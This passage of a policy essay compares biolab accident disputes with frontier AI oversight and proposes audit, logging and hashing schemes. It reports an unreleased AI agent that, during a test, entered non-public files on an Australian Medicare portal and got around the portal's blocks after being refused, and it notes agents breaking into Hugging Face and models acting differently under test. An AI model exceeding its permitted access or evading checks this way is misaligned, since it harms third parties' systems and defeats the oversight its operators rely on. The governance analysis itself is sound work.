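In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the autopsies. Meselson's team interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day, 2 April 1979. The investigation succeeded 13 years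 after the outbreak, without any prior inspection, because the government had stopped obstructing it and the pathologists had kept evidence.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started work without replacing it. A competent inspector might have noticed such poor maintenance, but the Soviet Union could not have let one in, because the work broke the Biological Weapons Convention. A state cannot prove that an illegal programme is run safely without revealing that the programme exists.

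Yeltsin's admission ended most of the argument about the outbreak. It came just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when relations with the United States were unusually good, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the admission and how much to the better relations. Neither ended suspicion of Russia's wider programme, as the failed visits of the 1990s showed.

### The Lugar Center

Georgia tried openness. Russian complaints about the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, date from 2012, according to Caucasus Watch's *Russia expresses concerns over Lugar Center*. The laboratory opened a year later. *Russia claims US tested bioweapons in Georgia* (Wright and Pandey, 2018) reported that Russia's defence ministry claimed in October 2018 that a secret US weapons programme at a medical site in Georgia had killed at least 73 people.

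Georgia had already invited every member of the Biological Weapons Convention to visit. On 14 and 15 November 2018, 22 experts and observers toured the site, including officials from 17 countries. One observer was Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London. The access she describes in *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (2018) was far greater than the WHO's team had at the Wuhan institute. The visitors went through every BSL-2 laboratory and the rooms of a US Army research unit based there, and four specialists spent three hours in the BSL-3 suite. Visitors could ask for documents on the spot, and saw biosafety committee minutes, training files and maintenance records. Staff also told them that some rooms meant for BSL-3 work had failed certification and that the centre used them for lower-risk work.

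The team concluded that it had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), which contains the team's report, states that such visits do not replace verification.

Russia had declined to take part, according to the Georgian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the MFA of Georgia*. When the team presented its findings in Geneva that December, delegates from Russia, China and three Western states commented. Some of their points were reasonable. The visit had no agreed method, which left room for politically motivated conclusions, and the visitors took no samples. Georgia had also chosen the dates, so a state with something to hide would have had time to move it.

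In May 2020 Russia again said that the centre's compliance with the treaty "raises questions", according to Civil.ge's *Russia Speaks against Lugar Center* (2020). Moscow asked to send its own experts, but Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking site, reports that Russia would accept only a visit without other countries or international organisations. Georgia refused this and offered another multinational visit that would include Russians.

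In its defence, Georgia's foreign ministry said that the Americans could not do independent research at the centre, which is hard to reconcile with Lentzos's account of the US Army unit presenting its own projects. But if Russia had wanted to find out what happened in the laboratory, it would probably have taken a place on the team. Russia's terms would have produced a Russian account and a Georgian one, with no neutral witness to judge between them.

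### The Ukraine consultations

Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, says Russia's campaign about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine began about a decade before the February 2022 invasion. That summer Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting, which Article V of the convention allows when one member has concerns about another. Members had held only one before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to damage its crops.

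Eighty-nine member states met in private in August and September 2022, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). Russia based its case on a US patent, the microbes in Ukrainian collections, a Turkish drone that could spray aerosols, and American funding. Ukraine and the United States replied with presentations and documents. The states reached no consensus on the outcome.

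In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos used public statements to sort states' responses. Only Russia alleged a violation. Eight states thought Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 took neither side and 25 said nothing in public.

In October Russia invoked Article VI, which lets a state complain to the UN Security Council and which no state had used before. Russia wanted the Council's 15 members to investigate and report back within about a month. On 2 November two members voted for the proposal, three voted against and ten abstained. A UN official had already told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

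Neither procedure included a visit to a Ukrainian laboratory, so this case tests consultation, not inspection. The 12 neutral states and others believed a verification procedure would settle such questions. The Lugar visit gives some reason to doubt this, although it was a much weaker procedure than the one they had in mind.

Russia kept up its accusations. At the convention's review conference that winter, it blocked any mention of the two procedures in the final document, according to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*. DFRLab's *Ukrainian biolabs* (2025) describes another surge of accusations in 2024, including a claim that bird flu had come from a Ukrainian laboratory. The Kyiv Post reported that Russia's defence ministry renewed its accusations in June 2026, shortly after ODNI published material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories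 abroad. ODNI had not alleged any weapons work. The State Department had also described the Ukrainian programme publicly in 2020, as the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* points out.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | International inspection beforehand | Response of the accused government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS escapes, 2003–2004 | No | Admitted the accidents and worked with outside experts | No lasting dispute |
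| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Denied the accident for 13 years | Suspicion until the admission of 1992 |
| Lugar Center, 2018 | No | Opened the whole site to foreign experts | Russia continued its accusations |
| Ukrainian laboratories, 2022 | No | Answered questions at a formal meeting | Russia continued its accusations |
| Wuhan, from 2020 | No | Allowed a short visit but refused the records | Dispute continues |

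The second column is the same in every row because nobody has tried regular inspection at a laboratory that later came under serious suspicion, so the cases cannot show directly what it would have done. They provide more evidence about openness after an accusation, which accompanied a quick end to the matter in the SARS cases but not in Georgia.

The relationship between accuser and accused distinguishes the cases better. No government had much to gain from a quarrel over the SARS escapes. In the other four cases, the governments were already rivals or, in Ukraine, at war.

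Five cases are too few to prove this, and they are probably a biased sample, because people write about suspicions that turned into disputes. If a foreign scientist visits a laboratory, finds nothing worrying and reassures her government, no dispute follows and the case does not appear in a table like this one. The comparison may therefore make assurance look less useful than it is.

### Rivalry, domestic politics and the scale of the harm

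Rivalry explains much of the conflict's timing. The United States and China had been in a trade war since 2018, two years before anyone accused a laboratory. China's dispute with Australia eased when political relations improved, though the origin of the virus was still unknown. A state that wants to damage a rival can also accuse it without evidence, as the HIV story about Fort Detrick shows.

The rivalry does not explain why people with no stake in it also remained unsure. The WHO's director-general proposed auditing laboratories in Wuhan, and most members of its advisory group thought they could not rule out an accident without the records. Some scientists took the possibility more seriously once they learned about the work at BSL-2. These people were responding to missing or worrying evidence about the laboratories, and better evidence could have changed their minds in either direction.

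Domestic politics kept the subject in the news. Missouri's description of its judgment goes well beyond what the judge decided, probably because voters care more about how the pandemic started than about competition law. Chinese officials also had a domestic motive. Many people in China were angry in early 2020 that the police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus and then died of it, and blaming a foreign army drew attention away from local failures. Both governments could use the origins question this way because it was unresolved, although the Missouri case suggests that politicians would have found other grounds for blame if it had been settled.

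The scale of the harm may matter most. Countries have reported more than seven million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO, compared with one death from the SARS escapes. After the 2004 accident in Beijing, an official lost his job. If China admitted that an accident had caused the pandemic, it would face demands for more compensation than any state has ever paid. Moodie and Evans point out that international law has no precedent for holding a country liable for a pandemic, and warn that the United States, with its own record of accidents, might regret creating one. Even an innocent government could fear such demands, and that fear is a reason to withhold records of even minor faults.

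A pandemic can do great harm without causing a lasting dispute about laboratories. The influenza pandemic of 2009 killed an estimated 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. The Australian virologist Adrian Gibbs suggested that a laboratory error might have produced the virus, and the WHO examined his argument and rejected it within days. Governments let the matter drop. People could suspect the Wuhan institute because it had been studying similar viruses near the first COVID-19 cases, but Gibbs's theory involved no such laboratory.

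The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the thesis. Rivalry and the scale of the losses probably explain most of the hostility. Missing assurance helps explain why the dispute has lasted, since neutral governments and scientists had no reliable evidence to confirm or refute the accusations. The lack of access after the outbreak seems to have mattered more than the lack of inspections before it, because the SARS laboratories had no such inspections either.

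### What earlier inspections could have changed

Suppose again that an observer starts with a 25% estimate that an accident in Wuhan caused the pandemic. The table compares three kinds of check that might have existed before 2020. In the first two, a clean result means inspectors found no serious faults, and in the third it means the stored evidence contains no trace of the virus. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented.

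| Check in place before 2020 | Chance of a clean result if there was an accident | Chance of a clean result if there was none | Estimate after a clean result | Estimate after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the BSL-4 laboratory only | 90% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Visits to every laboratory, including BSL-2 | 60% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Regular copies of virus inventories and staff blood samples, held abroad | 20% | 95% | 7% | 84% |

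Visits to the BSL-4 laboratory would have changed nothing, because the bat coronavirus work took place elsewhere. An observer who visited every laboratory would have learned something about the institute's general standards, but not what happened there in autumn 2019. A bad report would have raised the estimated probability of a laboratory origin more than a good one would have lowered it. An innocent but careless institute would have come under more suspicion, much as Fort Detrick did after the CDC stopped its work.

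The third check comes closest to settling the question. It is more a way of preserving evidence than an inspection. A neutral body would already hold copies of the files, so sceptics could not object that someone had altered them after the outbreak. The WHO's inventory of the two smallpox collections is a modest precedent. The check would still miss a virus that nobody had recorded, or an infection in a worker who gave no later blood sample. China would also have had to agree to the check at a time when it saw no need for one.

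Inspections might have been more useful for preventing an accident than for explaining one. Inspectors who read the biosafety committee's minutes could have urged the institute to move work with live bat coronaviruses from BSL-2 to BSL-3. If the institute had agreed, an infection would have been less likely and critics would have had one less reason to suspect the institute, whether or not an accident later happened.

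Regular inspections would also have made a refusal easier to interpret. China had never let foreign inspectors audit the institute, so its refusal in 2021 was consistent with a general objection to them. If it had admitted inspectors every two years for a decade and then shut them out, other governments could reasonably have asked what had changed. Pandemic travel restrictions would have innocently explained the refusal at first, as they probably do the gap in visits to VECTOR, but not for years.

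No laboratory inspection could have shown which animals were for sale at the Huanan market or whether they were infected. If the virus came from one of them, a perfect record would have weakened the case against the institute but left the true source unproven, and politicians could still have used that doubt.

Agreement about the facts would not have settled what to do about them either. Moodie and Evans note that even under treaties with strong verification, member states have struggled to decide how to respond to a proven violation. If inspectors had shown that an accident in Wuhan caused the pandemic, governments would still have had to argue about who should pay, and no treaty had rules for deciding that.

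## How far frontier AI development resembles high-containment laboratories

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. During the test, the agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The Australian government learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI emailed it almost 12 weeks later. The damage was slight, but Australia was in much the same position as a country worried about a foreign laboratory. An accident abroad had affected it, and it could not check how well the operator controlled the work.

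Comparing frontier AI developers to high-containment laboratories relies on four claims: an accident can harm other states, outsiders cannot see how competent the operator is, no binding common standard exists, and the leading operators are in rival states. These claims are largely true of AI and describe the outsider's problem well. The comparison is less useful for finding a solution, because AI developers have nothing to show a visitor that is as dependable as a laboratory's filter test.

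### What AI developers borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took the idea of graded levels directly from biosafety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the precautions:

- **ASL-1:** models that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
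- **ASL-2:** models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose help is too unreliable to matter or no better than a search engine's.
- **ASL-3:** models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree.
- **ASL-4 and above:** left undefined in 2023, because such models did not yet exist.

Anthropic also promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established this.

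That uncertainty is one limit of the analogy. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, and doctors may have studied the disease for decades, but an AI developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic also wrote the levels, tests its own models and decides which level applies. Laboratories assess their own risks too, but usually under national rules that they did not write.

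ASL-3 safeguards mainly make it harder to steal a model or use it to help build weapons. In a laboratory, most of these safeguards would count as biosecurity. The Australian incident involved no thief and no malicious user, so it was closer to a failure of biosafety.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 is organised around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The new version dropped the earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

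A reasonable defence of this change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. But outsiders can rely less on a promise that depends on what competitors do. A BSL-4 laboratory whose ventilation fails is expected to stop work even if a rival laboratory is about to publish. The Risk Reports give outsiders more to read, but like the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, they are the operator's account of itself.

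OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie stricter safeguards to what a model can do, but use different names and definitions. Two companies could therefore treat equally capable models differently, much as countries differ over the containment level for Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

### The Medicare incident

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Its statistics portal gives researchers aggregate figures and holds no individual patient records. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent was an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages.

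The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn in Australia (18 June in California) | The agent opens the non-public files |
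| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal and takes it offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
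| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations from a review |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The company found the Medicare incident only because it then searched the records of earlier training and test runs for other incidents. It took four weeks to report what it had found, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has some reason to check before it alarms a foreign government, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at the hearing that it would have been better to pass on partial information sooner.

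Albanese also objected to how OpenAI gave the warning. OpenAI had treated the matter as technical and written to the agency's technical staff. Kwon agreed that this was not good enough, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. The prime minister's office was first told nine days after the email. During that time Services Australia tested the weakness, rated the incident as low in impact and called in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Services Australia had not yet told the AI Safety Institute, which might have had the most questions about the agent itself.

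### What Australia could check for itself

| Question | Could Australia answer it alone? | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the portal have a weakness? | Yes | The agency's own testers confirmed it |
| Did the agent do more on the portal than OpenAI reported? | Partly, from the portal's logs | The government has not published the findings of its review |
| Which other government sites did OpenAI's agents enter? | Partly, from each site's logs | OpenAI had confirmed at least five federal and state sites by 6 October |
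| What had OpenAI asked the agent to do, and with what safeguards? | No | OpenAI's account |
| Did OpenAI's search find every incident? | No | The search was still under way in October |

Once OpenAI had warned it, Australia could test its own website and compare its own logs with OpenAI's account, whereas foreign governments had no independent records of what happened inside the Wuhan laboratories. But Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

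Early official statements seem to have relied heavily on OpenAI. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister said there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been accessed or that the agent still had a way in. OpenAI's email had said much the same. Agency staff had not finished checking the claim, as they were still going through the logs that day to make sure the agent had done nothing else.

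Later findings complicated the first public account. On 24 September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. At one of these sites, which belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data. Marles may have been right that it obtained only public information there, but the attempt was hardly normal. Shortly before the October hearing, OpenAI told New South Wales about another breach, this time within 48 hours.

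The government announced a forensic investigation with help from ASD and a "rapid review" by the prime minister's department. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered how Australian agencies had prepared and responded, whether the law was adequate, and what AI companies should have to report, but did not mention examining OpenAI's own systems. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia therefore has OpenAI's explanation of why the accident happened, but apparently no independent one.

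At the October hearings, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese said in November that reporting would become mandatory. But the recommendation says only that the government should "consider" a mandatory scheme, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and Australia does not plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027.

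The incident caused anger but no lasting rupture. The same was true of the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004, which also did limited harm and which the authorities admitted.

### How well the four claims hold

The Medicare incident is direct evidence that an accident at an AI developer can affect another state. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, so the case was not isolated. But the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, whereas the Lanzhou release infected more than 10,000 people. No AI accident has done as much harm as a pandemic, so the idea that one could rests on forecasts and tests. Many governments take the possibility seriously. At a British summit in 2023, more than 20 of them, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged that many of the risks of AI are international (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,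 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

The claim that outsiders cannot see an operator's competence holds up best. The agent was an unreleased model, so a foreign government could have tested every product OpenAI sold without learning how the company controlled that model. Visitors who toured the BSL-4 suite in Wuhan had a similar problem, because most of the coronavirus research took place elsewhere.

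General expertise could not replace information about the company. On 11 August ASD (2026) warned organisations that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses in online services "at speed and scale". By 12 August OpenAI had recorded such a case on an Australian government website, but ASD did not learn of it until 15 September.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge a company's assurance that it has found nothing. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government site. As an invented example, suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30% chance that such a breach occurred. If the company's search would find a breach 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 4%. If the search would find one only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 26%. Australia had no way of knowing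 which of these searches was closer to Anthropic's.

AI developers also have no binding common standard. Some jurisdictions have passed laws, but none applies everywhere. AI regulators lack an equivalent of the WHO manual, which gives biosafety regulators detailed guidance. ISO published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but it is voluntary and, like ISO 35001, mainly concerns how an organisation manages risk. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, so a common standard would cover far fewer operators than one for the world's BSL-3 laboratories.

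The final claim, about rivalry, matters more for AI than for laboratories. BSL-4 laboratories operate in more than 20 countries, while most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The Medicare incident involved two allies, and Australian officials largely accepted that it was an accident. If the same agent had opened files at a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American espionage. The ministry's logs would have recorded what the agent did but not who had told it to.

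Kwon himself told the hearing that other people could use agents in this way on purpose. A developer would then have to convince a rival government that the intrusion was unintended and that the developer was competent enough to prevent another. Laboratories have to show the same two things after an escape, but an escaped virus does not usually look like an attempt to spy on a government.

### Where the comparison breaks down

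**Engineering.** A technician can test a laboratory's exhaust filter by releasing a fine aerosol on one side and measuring how much comes through. The result means much the same in a US laboratory in Atlanta as in a Russian one in Koltsovo. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of this test. They can stage examples of bad behaviour and count how many their monitoring catches, but this does not show how often it would catch behaviour nobody thought to stage. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

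There is little evidence that biosafety standards prevent accidents, so the difference in reliability between laboratory and AI containment should not be exaggerated. Even so, a laboratory can prove that some of its barriers work, and a virus is easier to contain because it cannot look for gaps. By contrast, Albanese said that an AI agent found a way around the blocks after the Medicare portal refused its requests.

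OpenAI had also connected the agent to the internet because the task required it. Companies may be able to keep an agent sealed off during a test, but they want to sell agents that can use the internet, whereas a vaccine laboratory has no reason to let a dangerous virus out.

Governments run most BSL-4 laboratories, so a foreign ministry can at least ask another government about them. Frontier AI developers are mainly private companies, and their home governments may not know much more about a particular test than outsiders do. Private ownership could make assurance harder to negotiate, but it can also make answers easier to get, since a company wants to keep its foreign customers. OpenAI sent an executive to apologise before a foreign parliament within four weeks of its first email, though it chose whom to send. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits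 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

A trained model is a set of files. Anyone who obtains them can copy them exactly and run them on suitable computers in another country, where an inspector at the original site cannot see them. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Pathogens also multiply, but they need suitable conditions to survive, and laboratories do not give samples of Ebola virus to the public. Inspecting a building therefore reveals less about where a model is in use than about where a pathogen is kept.

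Copying can also help an investigator. Investigators in Wuhan could not rerun the events of autumn 2019, but if an AI developer has kept the model and a record of its instructions, others could run the same task again in a simulated setting. They would need to run it many times to estimate how often the agent misbehaves, since it may act differently from one run to the next.

**Logs.** An infected worker may have no symptoms and leave no record, but an AI agent's actions usually pass through computers that can record them. OpenAI was able to reconstruct an event it had missed for almost two months. If laboratories could reconstruct events this way, the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 might have been much shorter.

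This advantage depends on the developer keeping the logs, searching them competently and sharing what it finds. OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few outside bodies could repeat such a search, although they could check samples. Companies can also delete or alter digital records. To address suspicions of tampering, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the logs when they record them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. It would prove that nobody had altered the logs since, but not that they were complete when the hash was made.

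It is harder for outsiders to check safety at an AI company than in a laboratory without learning secrets. To judge how well the company controls a model, an assessor may need to see its training methods, test results and the model's weaknesses. This information is valuable to competitors and may also be valuable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. American concern about commercial secrets helped to defeat the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and AI companies have more to lose from a careless or dishonest assessor than most laboratories do.

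### What published comparisons conclude

Research on AI governance more often compares AI with nuclear technology than with laboratories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons are a single kind of military device, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital, hard to detect and quick to change, that private companies play a large part in developing it, and that people disagree about its risks.

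Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Researchers can borrow concepts from the nuclear field, learn from policies that failed, and use bold past proposals to widen the range of options governments will consider. If a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI, finding out why is useful in itself.

This fairly answers the claim that analogies between unlike things teach nothing, but it is weaker evidence that any particular proposal would work. The selection of works may also make the analogy look more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that used the nuclear field to make recommendations for AI. Someone who examined the field's history and concluded that it had little to offer would be less likely to write one.

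The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI inspection scheme the same way if American companies wrote the standards and supplied most of the experts. Hatz also reports Ding's finding that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Rivals could therefore find it easier to exchange simple safety practices than to examine each other's models.

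Wasil and colleagues examine a wider range of cases: the IAEA, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, a group of states that coordinates export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that verification is essential, and that the lack of it undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. They also expect states that see greater risks from AI to accept more openness about it.

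Their own cases suggest a narrower conclusion, that inspection is most useful for checking a warning from someone else. Defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then went there and found violations. Similarly, officials in Australia missed the intrusion for months but confirmed the weakness within five days of OpenAI's email.

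The agreements in this study also deal mainly with weapons, so they are more a test of states' intentions than of operators' competence. Laboratories are a better comparison for accidents, provided that the comparison leads to specific practices. A general call for AI companies to "manage risk" is easy to accept but hard to verify. Requiring them to log every incident, rehearse emergencies and agree in advance whom to call would be easier to verify, and would have kept OpenAI's warning out of a public inbox that staff checked only once a day.

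## What assurance between states about AI would need

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. A government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. The history of high-containment laboratories suggests what evidence it would want.

The table lists nine requirements, the laboratory case behind each one, and how strongly that case supports it.

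| Requirement | Laboratory case | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline set before any incident | No international body had inspected the Wuhan institute before 2020 | Moderate. A baseline would have made China's later refusal easier to interpret, but the SARS escapes caused no lasting dispute without one |
| Tests of practice as well as paperwork | The Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant | Strong for safety, weaker for trust between rivals |
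| Coverage of the risky work, whatever its official level | The Wuhan institute studied bat coronaviruses at BSL-2 and BSL-3 | Strong |
| Assessors whom the doubting state accepts | American inspectors' findings at Fort Detrick did not reassure China | Moderate. Russia declined to join even a multinational team at the Lugar Center |
| Records that would reveal later alteration | Nobody abroad held copies of the Wuhan institute's files | Strong |
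| An investigation procedure agreed in advance | China refused the laboratory audits that the WHO proposed in 2021 | Moderate. A formal procedure existed for the Ukrainian laboratories and settled nothing |
| Reciprocity | The smallpox inspections, which cover both rivals, have lasted | Moderate |
| Protection of secrets | Fears for secrets helped to defeat the 2001 verification protocol | Strong |
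| Terms that make admitting an accident cheaper than hiding it | China admitted the small SARS outbreak of 2004 but would face huge claims over COVID-19 | Weak, because there are few cases to compare |

### Evidence collected before an accident

A baseline for an AI developer could be a dated file that an outside assessor checks every few months. It would list the models the company runs as agents, including unreleased ones, and which can reach the internet. It would describe how the company monitors them and record every incident in the past year. After an accident, investigators could compare the company's account with the file. If the company had logged two or three minor incidents every month for two years but none in the month of the accident, investigators could start by asking why.

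An assessor could check monitoring in practice by making an agent do something forbidden in a sealed copy of the company's systems, such as opening files unrelated to its task, and seeing whether the monitoring staff notice. If they notice all *n* test cases, the assessor can be 95% confident that they would notice at least a fraction 0.05^(1/*n*) of cases of that kind.

| Planted cases, all noticed | Detection rate is at least |
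|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

Reading a random sample of the company's records would reveal much less. If one transcript in ten million contains a break-in, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Assessors could widen the range of planted cases by copying real incidents from other companies, which would give states a reason to share incident reports.

Coverage should depend on what an agent can do, because testing only the models on sale would miss unreleased agents like the one in the Medicare case. A workable rule might cover every agent that can act on outside computers without a person approving each step, whether the company is training, testing or selling it. Such a rule would include many harmless runs, so assessors would have to concentrate on the agents with the fewest restrictions.

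### Choosing the assessors

The smallpox inspections work partly because the WHO sends an international team and lets the rival laboratory send observers. It is not clear who could fill the WHO's role for AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.) Washington would therefore probably reject a UN inspectorate, and Beijing would probably reject an American auditing firm.

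The two governments could borrow a method from commercial arbitration. They would list perhaps 30 specialists from several countries, each government would strike out anyone it did not trust, and teams would come from the rest. They would need to do this before an accident, because a state under suspicion has reasons to delay. The method would not satisfy a government that wants to keep an accusation alive, but that government would look less credible if it dismissed assessors it had approved.

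Reciprocity gives each side a reason to treat the other's assessors well, but in nuclear arms control it has not always kept inspections going. Wasil and colleagues describe how START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each side inspect the other's sites at short notice and keep a permanent presence at some of them. A joint commission resolved disputes in private. Russia halted inspections under a successor treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

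The smallpox inspections continued through the same war, probably in part because they reveal little about either country's armed forces. An arrangement for AI would probably be more likely to survive a crisis if it also left out military systems, but then it would not cover some of the most worrying agents.

Most countries cannot offer reciprocity because they have no frontier AI developer. A country like Australia could instead make access for assessors a condition of selling AI services to its government.

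Assessors could protect the developer's secrets by working on its premises and taking away only the answers to agreed questions. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network, they might ask whether the agent had internet access and whether anyone had told it to enter that network. They can test the agent's behaviour without copying the model or learning how it was trained. A dishonest developer could show them a different model, but they could detect the substitution if they already held a hash of the original.

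### Records and investigations

Hashes can also show whether the logs have been altered. Each day the developer would calculate a hash from that day's agent logs and the previous day's hash, then send it to a neutral body or to the other government. The hash reveals nothing about the contents of the logs. If someone later altered an entry for 3 March, the recalculated hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the copies already sent.

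A company could still leave a run out of its logs before calculating the hash. Investigators could look for gaps by comparing the company's logs with those of the victim and the internet provider, and with the data centre's records of when its chips were busy. The company would also need to keep its logs for long enough. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare intrusion, so deleting logs after 30 days would have left nothing to search.

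Keeping logs for a year should be affordable. Archive storage costs roughly $1 to $4 per terabyte per month, so storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI was reviewing would cost about $50,000 to $200,000 a month. The company was spending far more than that to search them.

States also need to agree on the terms of an investigation before a crisis. The World Health Assembly called for a search for the origin of COVID-19 in May 2020, and the foreign experts reached Wuhan eight months later. Civil aviation has a faster system. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered may send representatives. A preliminary report is due within 30 days.

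Some Chinese specialists also look to aviation. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, cited it as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation. He also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

States may not use a procedure even when they have one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Such a demand amounts to an accusation. An AI investigation should therefore begin automatically whenever an incident meets an agreed definition, as investigations of air crashes do, so that no government has to accuse another to start one.

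### The cost of admitting an accident

Suppose a state suffers harm *A* if it promptly admits an accident. If it hides the accident, it suffers harm *B*, but only if others discover the truth, which has probability *p*. The average harm from hiding is then *pB*, so admitting the accident does the state less harm only if *A* is less than *pB*. If the chance of discovery is 20%, *B* has to be more than five times *A*.

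After a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, *A* could be so high that no realistic penalty for concealment would be five times as large. Preserved records help by raising *p*. States could also lower *A*, for example by capping the compensation owed by a state that reports an accident within 72 hours. Another way to lower it is to follow the aviation rules, under which crash investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

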